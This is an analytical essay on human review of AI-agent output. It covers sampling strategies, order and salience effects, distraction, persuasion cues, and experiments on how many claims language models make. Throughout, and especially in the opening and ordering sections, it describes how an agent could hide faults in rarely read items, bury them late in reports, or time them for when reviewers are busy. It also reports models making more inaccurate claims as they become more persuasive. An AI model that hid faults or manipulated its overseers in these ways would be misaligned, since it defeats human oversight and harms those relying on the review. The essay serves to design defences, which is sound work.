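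Random sampling wastes a reviewer's time if she knows where faults are likely to be. Suppose she can read five of 20 items. Four of the 20 are database scripts, which contain half of all faults, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 16. Reading five random items catches 25% of faults on average, while reading all four scripts and one other item catches 53%. However, the AI agent may be able to move risky code out of the scripts and into one of the other items. She would then catch the fault only 6% of the time, because she reads just one of those 16.

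She can compromise by reading a random sample of the scripts and a random sample of the other items. In the last column of the table, a missed fault is assumed to do 3 units of harm in a script and 1 unit anywhere else.

| Items she reads | Faults caught if half are in scripts | Faults caught if the agent hides them where she reads least | Expected harm per fault if the agent picks the most harmful place |
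|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 25% | 25% | 2.25 |
| Two scripts, three others | 34% | 19% | 1.50 |
| Three scripts, two others | 44% | 13% | 0.88 |
| Four scripts, one other | 53% | 6% | 0.94 |

If all faults were equally harmful and the reviewer suspected the agent of hiding them, she would do best to give every item the same chance of being read. If faults in scripts are three times as harmful as faults in other items, equal chances would mean reading scripts too rarely, and she limits the damage most by reading three scripts and two other items. Someone other than the agent has to decide which items count as risky, since the agent could otherwise label its worst code as routine.

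### Economists and the top of the list

Even experts reading about their own subject favour whatever comes first. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In 2013 and 2014 the list averaged 20 papers, and their order depended on when staff finished processing each one. Authors couldn't predict that timing, and the order had no significant relation to signs of quality such as a highly cited author.

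In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) used this near-random order to compare 2,110 papers with others in the same week's email. The first paper received 33% more views and about 30% more downloads. In a sample from 2012 and 2013, it also received 27% more citations, so its position affected the research that economists went on to use as well as what they clicked on. Views fell by about 1% with each place down the list, although the last paper received about 16% more views than this decline would predict.

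Subscribers who looked at every title and chose the most useful papers would have produced no such pattern. If they had read down the list until they found enough papers, views would have declined gradually. Views did decline this way to some extent, but Feenberg and colleagues think the jump at the top fits skimming better. A skimming reader has little time or expects an interruption, and looks mainly at prominent places. The first paper's advantage in views was 39% in lists of more than 20 papers and 30% in shorter ones. It was also smaller in July and August, when academics may be less busy. Feenberg and colleagues say their evidence can't clearly separate the possible explanations.

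These percentages don't carry over directly to code review, because choosing something interesting to read is different from searching for a fault. An engineer responsible for a payments system has a stronger reason to read to the end. But expertise alone probably wouldn't protect her from the effect of order, because subscribers with university email addresses still viewed the first paper 28% more often.

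The NBER responded by randomising the order. This stops order from consistently favouring the same kinds of paper, though it doesn't make anyone read more. A company with several reviewers can gain more by giving each of them a different random order. If five engineers each read the first five of the 20 items in their own order, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them reads the faulty item. If they all receive the agent's order, they all read the same five items. Four engineers who divided the list between them would cover all 20 by reading five each.

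### What stands out

Randomising the order does not correct for an item that stands out wherever it appears. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) identify three properties that draw attention automatically: contrast with surroundings, surprise compared with what a person remembers, and prominence in view or in memory. People give too much weight to whatever has these properties and too little to everything else.

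In their model, a person values an option by multiplying each attribute a by a weight π and adding up the results:

V = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + …

Salience leads reviewers to give more weight to the attributes that stand out and less to the others. For illustration, suppose an engineer is reviewing a change that has a speed gain worth 6 and a security risk worth −7. If she weights both at 1, the total is −1 and she rejects the change. If a large chart of the speed gain raises its weight to 1.2 and lowers the weight on the risk to 0.8, the total becomes 7.2 − 5.6 = 1.6 and she approves it. Her decision changes even though she has seen both figures and both are accurate.

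A value contrasts more with the alternatives the further it is from their average. The same difference stands out less when the numbers are larger, so a rise from 1 warning to 3 is more noticeable than a rise from 101 to 103. An agent that never clears old warnings from its logs therefore makes new ones easier to miss, intentionally or not.

Highlighting can also undo much of the effect of volume. Bordalo and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Treisman and Gelade in which people looked for a red letter T. They found it quickly among any number of blue Ls, but had to search one letter at a time when it was among a mixture of blue Ts and red Ls, because no letter stood out. A single well-chosen highlight might thus let an engineer find the important item in a list of 200, but if half the list were highlighted, she would have to search item by item again. A highlight in the wrong place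 is worse than none, since people find a target less reliably when the picture also contains a conspicuous, unrelated object.

A true warning can still lead to a worse decision. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a smartphone can break, then sells overpriced insurance. Similarly, an agent could accurately flag a small formatting risk at the top of its report and draw the engineer's attention away from a larger risk further down. Experience offers some protection, just as a practised driver is not usually distracted when someone appears on the pavement.

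### Which possibilities come to mind

Salience can also affect which explanations a reader considers. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models a person who faces more possibilities than she can keep in mind and so focuses on those most typical of the news she has just received.

Suppose a piece of software could be any of five equally common types, which pass a demanding test 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the time. An engineer who sees it pass once should raise her belief that it is the best type from 20% to 28%. But a pass also brings the best type to mind. The model therefore multiplies each type's chance of passing by its "representativeness" raised to a power θ, where representativeness is that chance divided by the average chance of a pass. Ba and colleagues estimate θ at about 1 for people with five possibilities to consider, which has the same effect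 as counting the pass twice. Her belief would rise to 36%, although imprecise reasoning then brings it part of the way back toward 20%.

In a set of experiments, participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags, knew how many red and blue balls each bag held, and estimated the chance that the ball came from each bag. They generally reacted too weakly to the ball's color when there were two equally likely bags, but most reacted too strongly when there were three, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11. In one version with five bags, participants had to click on a bag before entering their estimate for it. They clicked first on the most representative bag three times as often as on the next most popular choice, and those who did so overreacted more.

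When Ba and colleagues removed this cue so that attention went to a bag more or less at random, participants underreacted on average. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) also found underreaction in both simple and complex problems without salience cues. The direction of the mistake therefore depends on how complicated the problem is and whether something points the reader to a particular possibility.

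Visual cues attracted much less attention in these experiments than representativeness did, so removing the red banners from a report may not be enough. If the report opens with a passed test, the engineer may think of an excellent change and overlook more ordinary possibilities, such as a change that works but is slow. The participants also knew that the ball was drawn at random, whereas an agent can choose which result its reader sees first.

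People may also overlook how strong a piece of evidence is. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) finds that insensitivity to a single feature of a problem makes people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An engineer who paid little attention to how thorough a test was would trust a superficial test too much and a demanding one too little.

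### Bad news on Fridays

Companies can choose the day and hour they announce their earnings, much as an AI agent can choose where in its output to put a fault. If investors are thinking about the weekend on Fridays, share prices should respond less to the news at first and catch up later. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) tested this on 143,583 announcements from 1995 to 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. The immediate price response was 15% smaller on Fridays and the delayed response was 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8% lower.

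However, companies that announce on Fridays may differ from those that don't. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes a test, conducted with Michaely and Rubin, that separated companies with at least one Friday announcement from those with none. Companies in the first group also drew weaker reactions than the others from Monday to Thursday, and each company's Friday reactions were no weaker than its reactions on other days. A seminar abstract by Michaely at the Tinbergen Institute (2013) reports the same result for earnings announcements. But Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, write that earnings are the one kind of US announcement for which the Friday effect remains after accounting for these differences between companies. They found no Friday effect in Australia.

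More direct measures also suggest that attention is generally no lower on Fridays. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) examined over 120,000 announcements, counting news articles, downloads of company filings and web searches, and measuring how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Attention was lower after the stock market closed, when downloads fell by 19%, and on the busiest reporting days, when they fell by 30%. These comparisons control for lasting differences between companies. They suggest that releasing bad news alongside a lot of other news hides it better than releasing it on a Friday or after the market closes.

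Companies announced worse news on Fridays, on busy days and after hours, and the news was worst on Fridays. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) reports that the worst Friday news came in the evening and that insiders then traded in the direction of the news, which suggests that managers chose the time deliberately. Investors seem to have partly recognized this pattern. DeHaan and colleagues found that share prices fell when a company scheduled an announcement for a Friday. They found no significant fall when a company scheduled one for a busy day or after hours, the times when attention was actually lower.

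### Telling helpful order from misleading order

An agent that puts the riskiest items first also steers the engineer, but to her benefit. In the example with four database scripts, an engineer who always reads only the first five items catches 53% of faults if the agent lists the scripts first, 25% if the order is random and 16% if the scripts come last. If the agent can identify the faulty item and places it after the fifth, she catches none.

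An outsider can therefore judge an order by its effect. The company could plant known faults in a set of items, give some reviewers the items in the agent's order and others the same items in a random order, and compare how many faults each group catches. Both groups need the same items for the reason that undermined the original Friday result. If reviewers miss more faults at the end of ordinary reports, that may be because the agent puts harder items there.

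This shows whether the order helps, but not whether the agent is hiding anything. An auditor could test for that by running the agent twice on the same faulty change, once with a failed test result that reveals the fault and once without it. On seeing the failed result, a helpful agent would move the faulty item up the list, while one that wanted approval above all would move it down. An agent that recognised the exercise as a test might behave better than usual, so the auditor should also look at real reports. If each report listed 20 items and only two of the last 40 faults were among the first five, a random order would produce a result that low about one time in 1,000.

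A single late placement is weak evidence of strategy, because innocent reasons for it are common. In any given year, 82% of the companies that deHaan and colleagues studied changed the weekday of their earnings announcement at least once, mostly, they think, for harmless administrative reasons. These changes make the occasional strategic one hard to spot. A company that uses AI agents could avoid this problem by fixing the order of items in advance, for example by having an independent tool rank them by risk. Any departure from the ranking would then be visible, and the agent would have to explain it.

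## Mental load, distraction and shortcuts

A good order helps the engineer reach the right item, but she may still misjudge it if colleagues keep interrupting her or if it is the fortieth change she has reviewed that day. Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly by giving students arguments for an unwelcome university policy and measuring how much their opinions changed. According to the field's two dominant theories, people who can't or won't think hard about a message tend to judge it by heuristic cues, which are surface features such as its length or its author's credentials.

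### Weighing arguments and following cues

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. It ranges from no thought to checking every argument against what she already knows. It depends on her motivation, for example whether the topic affects her personally, and on her ability, which is lower if she is distracted, knows little about the subject or can't follow the text. When motivation or ability falls, cues such as an expert author or the sheer number of arguments have relatively more influence. Petty and Cacioppo add that opinions based on arguments last longer and predict behaviour better than opinions based on cues.

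The same feature can affect people in different ways. A long test report might persuade one engineer by its contents, persuade another by its length, and discourage a third from reading it. The theory can therefore fit many results, which makes it hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance which effect they expect.

The heuristic-systematic model has a more explicit criterion for when people stop thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that a reader compares how confident she is with how confident she wants to be. She first tries to close the gap with simple rules such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength". If she is still not confident enough, and has the time and knowledge, she studies the arguments.

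A cue can therefore make the engineer confident enough to stop reading, even if it gives her no information about whether the change is sound. Suppose 70% of changes are sound and she wants to be 90% sure before she approves one. A long, polished description makes her feel 90% sure, so she reads no further. If the agent writes equally polished descriptions for all its changes, 30 in every 100 she approves are faulty, when she expects ten.

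Cues and arguments can also work together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe three patterns: careful thought may override a cue, both may sway the reader in the same direction, or the cue may affect how she interprets the arguments. They say Petty and Cacioppo's theory differs by treating the two routes as mutually exclusive, but Petty and Cacioppo themselves claim only that cues become relatively less important as scrutiny increases.

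### Likeable administrators and nine arguments

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) presented students with an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position. The administrator first praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while others expected a different topic. The table shows how far the opinions of 183 students moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale.

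| Student expects to discuss the topic | Administrator | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likeable | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Yes | Unlikeable | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| No | Likeable | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| No | Unlikeable | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments moved opinions significantly more than two, and the administrator's likeability made no significant difference. Among the others, only likeability had a significant effect. But when Chaiken tested directly whether these effects differed between the two groups, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25). Even students who expected a discussion moved much further for the likeable administrator when there were only two arguments. This may mean that likeability matters more when there are few arguments, but with 20 to 26 students in each cell, it could also be chance.

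A second experiment, with 80 students, gave clearer results. Each student read arguments for dividing the academic year into three terms, either one from a likeable administrator or five from an unlikeable one. When the new calendar would not start for several years, the likeable administrator moved opinions by 4.68 points and the unlikeable one by 2.18. When it could start soon, the unlikeable administrator moved them more, by 3.73 points against 2.78. The effect of the start date on the gap between the administrators was significant this time, although the unlikeable administrator's lead was not significant on its own.

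Opinions based on likeability also faded. In the first experiment, the likeable administrator's effect on students who had no reason to think carefully fell from 2.59 to 1.65 points in about ten days. The fading wouldn't help the engineer much, because a change goes live as soon as she approves it.

In both of Chaiken's experiments, the number of arguments is a measure of content. It can also be a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo (1984) showed in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* by varying number and quality separately. Students read three or nine arguments for a compulsory final examination that would begin either the following year or ten years later. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one compared examining only graduate students to racial discrimination. Petty and Cacioppo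 chose weak arguments that were no harder to understand than the strong ones.

Students whom the examination would not affect agreed more when given nine arguments than three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain this by the rule that long messages are strong, which a reader can apply without judging whether any of the arguments are valid. Students facing the examination were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but less by nine weak arguments than by three.

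The second result suggests that padding a case can make it less persuasive to an attentive reviewer. *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change* (Friedrich et al., 1996) found that adding weak arguments to strong ones made a message less persuasive. Such a mixture is closer to what an agent would send.

### How solid these results are

The contrast between strong and weak arguments is artificial. *Top 10 reasons* notes that this research compared strong arguments with specious ones and left out the mildly strong ones that people usually meet. A specious argument may be so obviously bad that anyone paying attention would reject it, whereas the engineer has to spot a subtle fault in a plausible explanation. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) objects that researchers call an argument strong if it produces favourable thoughts in a trial group. If their strong arguments then fail to persuade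 involved readers, they can keep the theory by concluding that the arguments weren't strong after all.

Johnson and Eagly reviewed the experiments in 1989 and found that involved readers were generally more open to strong arguments. The finding that involved readers are less persuaded by weak arguments has held up less well. It came mainly from researchers connected with Ohio State University, where much of this research began.

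Large replications have focused on a related experiment from 1983, in which argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated it at about 20 universities and found no such difference. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) blamed the materials and found the effect with revised ones. Ebersole and colleagues then tested the revised version on 1,219 people at nine sites and also found the effect, though it was much smaller. The basic claim therefore seems right, but the original experiments, with a few dozen people in each group, probably overestimated the size of the effect.

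### What distraction does to an argument

Distraction reduces people's ability to think about a message without changing how much they care about it. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a recommendation that their university raise its fees while noting where an X appeared on a screen. At the most demanding level, a new X appeared every few seconds. Some students heard weak arguments, which were easy to rebut, and others heard strong arguments, which were hard to rebut. As distraction increased, the weak arguments became more persuasive and the strong ones less so, because distracted listeners think of fewer objections to a weak argument and notice less of what is good about a strong one. In later experiments, giving distracted people more time to think removed the effect.

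A perfectly rational reader would also be swayed less by the strength of an argument when distracted, so this effect need not be a failure of reasoning. Suppose half of all recommendations are right, and only these have strong arguments. An attentive reader correctly judges whether an argument is strong or weak 80% of the time, and a distracted reader 60%. If each knows how reliable her own judgment is, the attentive reader's confidence that a recommendation is right averages 68% when the arguments are strong and 32% when they are weak. The distracted reader's averages are 52% and 48%. Distraction makes her more confident in weak cases and less confident in strong ones, but her average confidence across all recommendations is still 50%.

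Distraction can still favour the sender if the reviewer starts out optimistic. Like a more complex report, distraction makes her impressions less reliable, so a bad impression may no longer be enough for her to reject a change. An agent that wants approval would therefore gain by sending its faulty changes when she is busiest, even if she correctly accounts for how busy she is.

### Believing what one reads under load

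If distraction made people believe more overall, rather than making them less discriminating, their behaviour would be harder to explain as rational. Gilbert proposed such an effect in 1991. *A Spinozan Model of Persuasion*, a thesis by Carpenter, summarises his idea as the claim that understanding a statement already involves believing it. In this account, rejecting the statement is a second step, which an interruption can prevent.

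In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) showed students two crime reports that crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red, and the students knew what the colours meant. The false statements made a robbery sound worse in one version of the reports and less serious in another. Half the students also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. The students then recommended prison terms.

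| Students | False statements make the crime sound worse | False statements make it sound less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 7.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Watching for digits | 11.2 years | 5.8 years |

Undisturbed students largely ignored the red statements. Distracted students recommended terms almost twice as long when those statements were damning. They were also more likely than undisturbed students to misremember false statements as true, but no more likely to misremember true ones as false.

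That lopsided pattern is the main evidence that belief comes first, but it has another possible explanation. Suppose the engineer reads 80 statements labeled true and 20 labeled false, then forgets half the labels of each kind. Her best guess is that any statement whose label she has forgotten is true, so she wrongly accepts ten false statements and rejects no true ones. Because most of what she reads is true, she makes the same kind of mistake as Gilbert's students even though she believes nothing automatically.

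Later experiments favour this kind of explanation. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated one of Gilbert's earlier experiments and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards belief did not extend to implausible statements, which people tended to treat as false from the start. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) returned to the crime reports and found that false statements influenced judgements and memory even when nobody was distracted. The bias therefore seems real, at least for plausible statements, but the evidence that it depends on mental load is weak.

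Carpenter tested a related prediction on 360 people, comparing those who formed an opinion while reading with those who formed one afterwards from memory. Those who relied on memory agreed more with the message, as the theory predicted. But strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones did, which the theory had not predicted. If the first result carries over to software, an engineer would do better to judge each part of a report as she reads it than to wait until the end.

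A plausible false statement in an agent's report is therefore a greater risk than an absurd one, whether or not the engineer is busy. Correcting it in a footnote may not be enough, since Gilbert's students were still influenced by statements they knew were false. Leaving the statement out would be safer. Repetition adds to the risk. In three experiments, it made even weak arguments more persuasive to people who gave them little thought, but not to people who thought about them carefully.

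### An irrelevant equation and needlessly long words

Needless difficulty can affect how readers judge a text as well as how well they understand it, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it impresses readers or puts them off. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. One abstract, chosen at random, had an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The abstract with the equation received the higher rating from 62% of people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

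Oppenheimer (2006) found the opposite for long words. In the first of five experiments, he took extracts from personal statements for graduate school and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in some of them with the longest synonym in a thesaurus. 71 students read the extracts and decided, on a scale from −7 to 7, whether to admit the applicant. The originals scored 0.67 on average, and the most heavily altered versions scored −2.1. Automatic replacement can produce clumsy or wrong words, which might explain the low scores. In another experiment, Oppenheimer therefore replaced long words in a difficult dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers thought the author more intelligent.

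Readers probably differ in whom they blame when a text is hard to follow. A sociologist who can't follow an equation may assume that it is beyond her and that the research is rigorous. A student struggling through a pompous personal statement knows what plain English looks like, and blames the applicant. Eriksson's mathematically trained readers could likewise see that the equation added nothing. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) similarly found that irrelevant neuroscience made bad psychological explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts.

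Another difference is that a reader can skip one equation and still understand the rest of the abstract, while long words slow her down in every sentence. Participants also judged the quality of research in one study and mostly the ability of an author in the other. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters most, and Eriksson's result comes from one sample and two abstracts. A better test would put both an equation and long words into the same texts and give them to both experts and novices.

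If responsibility is what matters, an agent would impress the engineer most with difficult material just outside her own field. A database specialist might recognize needless jargon about databases but accept a page of cryptography on trust. Assigning reviewers by expertise would then protect against both honest misunderstanding and being swayed by difficulty.

### Rational economy or rule of thumb

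These theories resemble rational inattention, though they use different terms. In both, people put in effort where it seems worthwhile. Chaiken's reader stops once she is confident enough, as the rationally inattentive engineer does at 90%, but rational inattention derives that threshold from the stakes and the effort that attention takes. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea of two routes. They treat an author's credentials and a technical argument both as evidence, and argue that cues seem to need less thought only because experimenters usually make them short and simple.

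The theories make different predictions when a cue carries no information. If long reports accompany better changes, relying on length is a sensible way to save effort. If they don't, a rational reader who knows this should ignore length however much effort they put in, whereas someone following a rule of thumb may keep trusting it.

In the best-known experiment on this, higher stakes made people rely less on shortcuts, but not in every case. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave people a description of a new answering machine. Some believed the description came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, and others that it came from a shop's promotional leaflet. When little depended on their opinion, people followed the source and ignored the arguments. When their opinion mattered and the arguments were clearly strong or clearly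 weak, they followed the arguments, and the source had an effect only if it agreed with them. But when the arguments were mixed, the source influenced people even if their opinion mattered, partly by changing what they thought of the arguments.

So higher stakes didn't remove the effect of the cue. But a rational reader would also rely on a magazine's reputation when the arguments were inconclusive, since a respected magazine is more likely to be right than an advertisement. This would be irrational only if people gave the source more weight than its record deserved, which the experiment didn't measure. Either way, telling the engineer that a change is important will help most when she can settle the question by reading, and least with borderline changes, where she most needs help.

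The stakes in all these experiments were also modest, usually a discussion or an examination that students expected to face. A 1970 experiment by Kahneman, described by Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, provides better evidence that incentives direct attention. People did two tasks at once and earned money for either only if they performed the main one perfectly. They gave the main task all the attention it needed and the other whatever capacity was left from second to second. A rationally inattentive person should behave this way, but the participants knew exactly which task mattered, and a reviewer of unfamiliar code may not.

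A second difference is in how readers allow for their own inattention. The rational reader corrects for it by the right amount, by definition, because she knows how noisy her impressions are. Oppenheimer's last experiment suggests that people try to correct, but only when the cause is obvious. Readers given a text printed with visibly low toner rated its author as more intelligent than readers of a normal copy did, apparently because they blamed the printer for the difficulty and overcorrected. When the difficulty came from long words or an awkward typeface, readers blamed the author. The overconfident readers in Jin and colleagues' game trusted their hurried sums and corrected too little.

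People may also fail to ask how reliable a cue is. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned that 80% of those polled supported, or opposed, a new examination. Some were told that the poll had asked ten students, and others that it had asked 1,000. If true support were 60%, a random poll of ten would still show 80% or more about one time in six, while a poll of 1,000 would almost never do so. Students who expected to sit the examination gave the larger poll more weight, but those it would not affect trusted both equally. Noticing the size of the poll takes hardly any effort, so the second group's behaviour looks more like a rule of thumb than a decision about whether the effort was worthwhile, although these students also had nothing to lose by being wrong.

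Rational inattention also assumes that the reader wants to be right, whereas the heuristic-systematic model allows for other motives. In another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students read a balanced essay before discussing it with a partner whose view they already knew. Students prompted to think about getting along with others shifted towards the partner's view, and those prompted to think about accuracy shifted much less, though both groups listed the same number of thoughts about the issue. An engineer who has promised her manager a release by Friday may likewise read a report carefully and still mostly find reasons to approve it. A second reviewer with no stake in the release might correct that, but a shorter report or a longer deadline would not.

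## How much an AI says and how much people believe

The longest messages in the psychologists' experiments contained nine arguments. A language model can make dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes, and since late 2024 researchers have run experiments large enough to measure how this affects people's opinions.

### Counting claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then used another model, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to count and rate 466,769 fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Claim density is the number of these claims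 in a conversation.

The models received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions that produced more claims generally produced larger shifts, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than any other feature, explaining 44% of the variation across all the experimental conditions. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added only about 0.4 points.

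This doesn't prove that the claims themselves change minds, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write more clearly or sound more confident. The correlation between claim density and persuasion is also imprecise because it is based on only eight instructions. The estimate is 0.76, but anything from 0.05 to 0.99 is plausible.

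The instruction doesn't work equally well for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same wording with four models in an experiment on 12,988 people and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. Three of the models became slightly more persuasive, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 became less so, raising support for its side by 13 percentage points instead of 17.

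In the 2025 experiments, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. Participants in these conversations therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims on average, while participants overall read about one.

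The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 claims may include false ones because it runs out of true ones.

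The models argued for whichever policy the researchers assigned, left-wing or right-wing, so a long list of points was mostly evidence of the model's ability to produce such lists. An engineer has the same problem when reviewing changes from an agent that can produce 25 reasons to approve any change.

### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the number of claims directly, by limiting how much an AI could write. They first compared leading models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. The models still shifted opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

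A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while an AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To try to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. They also limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

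| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Shift in opinion, compared with the uncapped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| Capped AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, but their improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance. The cap had a much clearer effect. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

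Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered more than charm. With the cap, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by six or seven. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion.

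However, the cap changed length and speed together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a short reply has time to think of objections or get bored, and either could weaken the AI's effect even if the number of claims made no difference. An experiment could separate the two by comparing long replies that arrive slowly with short ones that arrive at once. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, instant replies may leave people less opportunity to argue back. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, though, and five to ten months later 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'.

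Even if the number of claims is what matters, the researchers can't tell which of three explanations is right. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people, like the students who agreed more with nine arguments than with three, may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Whether a shorter report would protect a reviewer depends on why longer ones persuade. One explanation is that each added claim is another chance to convince the reader. If each claim had a 5% chance of convincing a given reader, 12 claims would convince 46% of readers and 37 would convince 85%. But an agent that knew the engineer well could get the same result with one well-chosen claim, so making it write less would not protect her. Tailoring had only a small benefit in the 2025 experiments, which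 counts somewhat against this explanation, although the models may just have been poor at guessing what would appeal to each person. If she is instead persuaded by the number of arguments itself, a shorter report would remove that cue.

Shorter messages don't always persuade less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a model argue with people in the US about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. Telling the model to keep its replies as short as possible cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18, yet belief fell by 13.8 points. That difference could be due to chance, but the short version was clearly not much weaker. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

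An effect of 0.30 points per claim would have made the short version about 2.6 points weaker, but the results make a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely. The same estimate would have predicted a loss of 7.5 points from the cap on the AI's replies, but the actual loss was 4.2. Both results would make sense if each extra claim adds less than the one before. The capped conversations were even shorter than the short version, at around 350 words. A model that has to be brief presumably drops its weakest points first, so halving the length of an agent's report may do little to make it less persuasive if the agent decides what to keep.

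### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people who read more also judge worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used exam and trivia questions instead. Its 301 participants read a model's answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

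For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The shortest explanations, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The two longer versions had medians of 24 to 34 words and 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% after the nine-word version and 50% for guessing.

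The model's internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for right answers than for wrong ones at least 75% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found that people did better in cases where the wording matched those probabilities, for example where an explanation began with "I am not sure" and the model's probability was low. A short, accurate statement of uncertainty was therefore more useful than another 80 words of reasons.

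Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a fictional model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
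|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(Wrong answers did better than right ones in the first row because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.)

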